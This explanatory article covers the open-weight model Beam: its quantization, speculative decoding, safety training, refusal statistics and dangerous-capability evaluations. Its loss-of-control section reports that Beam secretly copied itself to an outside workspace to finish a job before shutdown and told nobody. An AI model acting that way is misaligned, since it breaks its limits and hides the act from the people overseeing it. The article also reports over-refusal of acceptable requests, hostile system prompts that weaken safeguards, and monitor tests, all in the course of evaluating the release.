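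Reflection applied NVFP4 only to the experts and left nearly everything else at 16 bits, so the file is larger than the simple estimate:

493.25 billion × 4.5/8 + 8.01 billion × 2 ≈ 293 billion bytes

Rounding the feed-forward networks in the three dense layers as well would have saved only another 1.4 GB. It would have moved the model's predictions away from the original's by about as much as going back to a worse method for choosing scales in all 49 mixture-of-experts layers.

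The lower-precision versions show little measured loss of quality. Across 22 benchmarks, the FP8 version scored on average 0.03 points higher than BF16, which is noise. The NVFP4 version scored 0.45 points lower on average, and it was behind on 16 benchmarks and ahead on four. Most of the individual differences could be chance, but the lopsided count suggests a slight real loss.

A more sensitive test compared the two versions' predictions on 2.1 million tokens of agent transcripts. The NVFP4 version and the original had the same most likely token 96.8% of the time. Many of the differences would be harmless, such as a choice between two synonyms.

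### Fewer GPUs and more users

Reflection measured all three versions on Nvidia B300 GPUs. In the test below, each request had 8,192 tokens of input and 1,024 of output. The last column shows the total number of tokens per second each GPU produced when every user received 50 tokens per second.

| Version | GPUs | Room in the KV cache (tokens) | Speed per user with 8 requests (tokens per second) | Output per GPU |
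|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 8 | 11.7 million | 126 | 211 |
| FP8 | 4 | 5.8 million | 102 | 331 |
| NVFP4 | 4 | 8.2 million | 168 | 1,263 |
| NVFP4 | 8 | 19.1 million | 199 | 882 |

On four GPUs, the BF16 weights would leave room for only 213,000 tokens of context. Both smaller versions can handle a full million-token context on four GPUs, so quantization halves the number of GPUs needed for Beam's longest inputs.

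NVFP4 produced six times as much text per GPU as BF16, although its files are only 3.4 times smaller. Part of this advantage came from running NVFP4 on fewer GPUs. When both versions used eight, the advantage was 4.2 times. It also depends on holding each user's speed at 50 tokens per second, because a faster version can serve many more users before their speed falls that low.

Reflection also replayed 393 recorded coding sessions, in which a typical request had 80,000 to 100,000 tokens of input. NVFP4 on four GPUs produced at least 3.7 times as much output per GPU as BF16 on eight. This test is a better guide to agent work. Older GPUs that can't calculate directly in NVFP4 would gain less.

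### Drafting several tokens at once

A large model usually generates one token at a time, and for each one the GPUs have to read billions of parameters from memory. The reading takes longer than the arithmetic, which leaves much of the GPUs' computing capacity idle. Speculative decoding uses that capacity to check several guessed tokens at once.

Beam's drafter, DFlash 2, has 1.93 billion parameters in five layers. It reads some of Beam's internal vectors and proposes the next seven tokens in a single pass. Beam then processes all seven together and calculates its own probabilities at each position. The software tests the proposals in order, keeps those that pass, and stops at the first failure. It replaces the failed token with one based on Beam's probabilities and discards the proposals after it. If all seven pass, Beam's calculation also supplies an eighth token.

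If the drafter gave token *x* a probability of *q*(*x*) and Beam gives it *p*(*x*), the token passes with this probability:

min(1, *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*))

When a proposed token fails, the software picks the replacement at random, in proportion to max(0, *p* − *q*), so it can only be a token to which Beam gives a higher probability than the drafter does. Suppose there are two possible tokens, `count` and `total`. The drafter gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while Beam gives them 0.6 and 0.4. A proposal of `count` passes with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, so the final text has `count` 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% of the time. A proposal of `total` always passes, which contributes 20%, and failed proposals of `count` become `total`, which adds another 20%. The final text therefore has `total` 40% of the time, and both tokens appear as often as if Beam had chosen alone.

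This works for any vocabulary. A token reaches the text as an accepted proposal with probability min(*p*, *q*) and as a replacement with probability max(0, *p* − *q*), and the two add up to *p*. A poor drafter slows generation but doesn't change the probabilities of Beam's output.

If each proposal passes with probability *a*, independently of the others, the average number of tokens per check with *k* proposals is:

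(1 − *a*^(*k*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

For *a* = 0.8 and *k* = 4, this is about 3.4. With seven proposals it rises only to 4.2, because each one counts only if all the earlier ones pass. Reflection measured an average of 4.38 tokens per check with seven proposals, which corresponds to an *a* of about 0.82.

The gain in speed was smaller than that, since drafting and checking both take time:

| Benchmark | Tokens per check | Speedup, one request | Speedup, 32 requests |
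|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.60 | 3.03 times | 2.75 times |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 4.58 | 2.54 times | 2.34 times |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 3.93 | 1.96 times | 1.89 times |

Checking several drafted tokens at once requires more reading from memory in a mixture-of-experts model, because the GPUs have to read every expert the tokens use. One token needs eight experts per layer, but eight tokens routed independently would need about 57 different ones. Neighboring tokens probably share more experts than that, but the extra reading helps explain why longer drafts usually made Beam slower. When Reflection checked 16 positions at a time instead of eight, Beam kept more tokens per check but ran more slowly in 11 of 12 settings.

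The drafter attends to only the last 4,096 tokens, so drafting takes little compute even in long sessions. On coding tasks from DeepSWE, the average fell from 5.7 tokens per check with short prompts to between 4.2 and 4.6 with prompts of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. Training the drafter took about 3,400 GPU-hours, a thousandth of the pretraining total. It was trained only on text generated by Beam or taken from the last stage of Beam's training, because its task is to predict Beam's output.

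### Fine-tuning Beam

Deutscher gives the example of a start-up that fine-tunes Beam to make it better at programming. Reflection also planned to release recipes for self-distillation, in which a model improves by learning from its own output.

Fine-tuning all of Beam's parameters takes far more memory than running the model, because the software must also store a high-precision copy of each parameter and the optimizer's running averages. Reflection's pretraining checkpoints came to 7.7 terabytes, or about 15 bytes per parameter instead of two. Developers often avoid this by freezing the original parameters and training a small number of additional ones.

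Fine-tuning a model on a new style or subject makes its output harder for the original drafter to predict, so generation may slow down until someone retrains the drafter. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, even if the new training data has nothing to do with safety. Developers can check for this by testing a model with Reflection's measurement tools before and after fine-tuning.

### Training Beam to refuse harmful requests

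Most of Beam's safety training took place in the second of its two specialist models, which handled conversation and safety. Reflection began with supervised fine-tuning. To create the examples, it gave a model the company's safety policy and a request, and had that model write several answers with its reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that helped with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. Another model then rewrote the reasoning so that it no longer recited the policy, and the specialist learned from these examples without seeing the policy. Reflection wanted the specialist to reason through the principles itself. After each round, Reflection looked for prompts that still produced bad answers and added them to the next round's data.

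In reinforcement learning, safety tasks made up 5% of the mixture, with about five harmful requests for each harmless one. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request to get around a model's refusals, the judge model received the original request as well as the specialist's answer.

This stage made the specialist refuse harmful requests 8.3% more often, but it helped with harmless ones 10.5% less often. Merging the specialists into Beam reversed about half of the increase in refusals of harmful requests and nearly all of the drop in help with harmless ones. In an early experiment with the same data and method, a specialist with 501 billion parameters refused about half as many harmless requests as one with 100 billion, but was slightly worse at refusing harmful ones.

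Reflection tested the result with its own Iris Safety Evaluations, which include 100 human-written conversations in each of 15 categories of harm. In about half of them, someone tries to get around the safeguards.

| Request | Right response | How often Beam gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly harmless | Help | 87.7% |
| Sensitive but acceptable | Help | 70.8% |
| Harmful, with unclear intent or an innocent framing | Refuse or redirect | 83.4% |
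| Clearly harmful | Refuse or redirect | 94.7% |

Overall, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, the highest rate among the open models tested, but it also turned away nearly three in ten sensitive but acceptable requests. Quantization made little difference to the rate for harmful requests, which was 89.7% for FP8 and 88.5% for NVFP4.

These figures come from a test that Reflection designed, with a scoring rule similar to the reward it used in training. Beam did worse on BioTIER, a set of biology questions from SecureBio, an outside organization. It refused 64.6% of the high-risk requests, compared with 77.1% for Meta's Muse Glimmer and 61.3% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. No other model refused more than 35.9%. Beam also answered 97.2% of the harmless questions, so it was less overcautious than on Reflection's own test. Both results suggest that its refusal rates depend heavily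 on who writes the questions.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Before the release, Reflection assessed four severe risks: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over the model. It rated all four "Limited", which means that Beam adds no material risk beyond that of open models already available. A model with worrying abilities can therefore still get this rating if those open models have them too.

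Beam scored 61% on a test of practical laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, where SecureBio's reference score for experts is 31%. It had the highest score of 13 open models, but the other 12 also scored above the expert reference, and four of them were within a point of Beam. Beam ranked eleventh on two tasks that required an agent to work with DNA sequences.

Reflection also ran a trial with 20 people who had no scientific training. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam and eight of the ten with Kimi scored zero. The average was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi, mostly because one Kimi user scored 56. Reflection concludes that neither model materially helps novices. The trial is too small to firmly support that conclusion, and it can't show how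 much either model helped because no group worked without one.

Beam attempted 50 hacking exercises from the security firm Irregular. It solved nine of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. Based on these results, Reflection describes Beam as a capable assistant for routine attacks, and it notes that a better harness could raise the score. The company kept collections of exploits and malware source code out of the training data, but it lists pretraining filters for individual types of harm as future work.

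The loss-of-control tests produced the most troubling result. An automated auditor gave Beam ordinary tasks in 16 simulated situations, each with an opportunity to weaken some control over the model. Beam never resisted shutdown or disabled its monitoring. But in one situation, when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, it began copying itself to an outside workspace so that the copy could continue, and told nobody. It usually acknowledged in its reasoning that this was not allowed. Across the three situations that tested for unauthorized persistence, Beam attempted a clear violation in about 30% of audits. All of these violations occurred in this one situation, so Beam probably attempted one in most of its runs.

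Reflection points out that Beam's stated aim was to finish the task, not to preserve itself, and that some other models passed only because they didn't notice the shutdown would interrupt them. Both points are fair, but an unauthorized copy is a problem whatever the motive. The result also matches Gray Swan's finding that Beam sometimes breaks a rule when it can't reach its goal within the rules.

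Training Beam to give shorter answers could have made its reasoning harder to monitor. Reflection checked this with the public tests from *Monitoring Monitorability*, comparing Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash at similar output lengths. A monitor could generally detect what Beam was doing at least as well as what GLM was doing. It was much better at noticing when Beam had accepted an answer because an authority endorsed it, scoring about 0.90 for Beam and 0.5 to 0.6 for GLM. The monitor scored low for both models when it had to notice that they had changed an ethical judgment to agree with the user. The tests don't include a version of Beam trained without the length penalty, so they can't show whether the penalty made its reasoning less informative.

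### Safeguards after the download

A company that runs its own model can screen requests and answers, close the accounts of people who misuse it, and replace the model if it finds a flaw. Reflection can't do any of this for a copy of Beam running on someone else's computer. The safeguards included in the weights are mainly learned refusals, which are stored in parameters that anyone with the weights can change. The process that trained Beam to refuse can also reverse that training, usually with far less data than the original training needed. Reflection's measurement tools can reveal the change but can't prevent it.

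Even without fine-tuning, whoever runs the model controls its system prompt. Reflection tested ten hostile system prompts, such as one telling Beam to ignore its safety training, and found that they could lower its refusal rate more than web search access did.

Removing dangerous material from the training data protects open weights more robustly, because a user then has to supply the missing knowledge instead of just getting the model to reveal it. Beam's high score on pathogen knowledge suggests that it learned plenty of such dangerous knowledge in training.

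Reflection can't recall the release. It could delete the files from Hugging Face, but existing copies would keep working and their owners could share them. The Apache 2.0 license is irrevocable for anyone who follows its terms, and those terms don't require users to keep the model's safeguards. A corrected version would help only the people who chose to install it.

Reflection's first argument for openness is that it gives customers control. Constantin quotes its chief executive as saying, "The only way to own intelligence is, by definition, if it's open." A customer with the weights doesn't depend on a supplier that can change the model, raise the price or cut off access. In the technical report, Reflection also says that openness spreads the benefits of AI beyond a few companies. It also signed an industry letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argues that open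 models strengthen competition and that lawmakers should prefer targeted rules to sweeping restrictions.

Reflection is right to argue that openness helps safety by letting outside researchers find weaknesses. But it helps less with fixing them, since attackers can study the same weights and keep using the old version. For severe harms, Reflection relies mostly on its claim that Beam adds little to what people can already download. Beam's middling results on many of the tests support this claim, and the standard is reasonable for a single release. But every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so a series of models could add a lot in total even if each one meets the standard.

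The decision to release Beam's weights was largely Reflection's own. According to FutureSearch, the White House finalized an exemption from pre-release security reviews for US open-weight models in August 2026.
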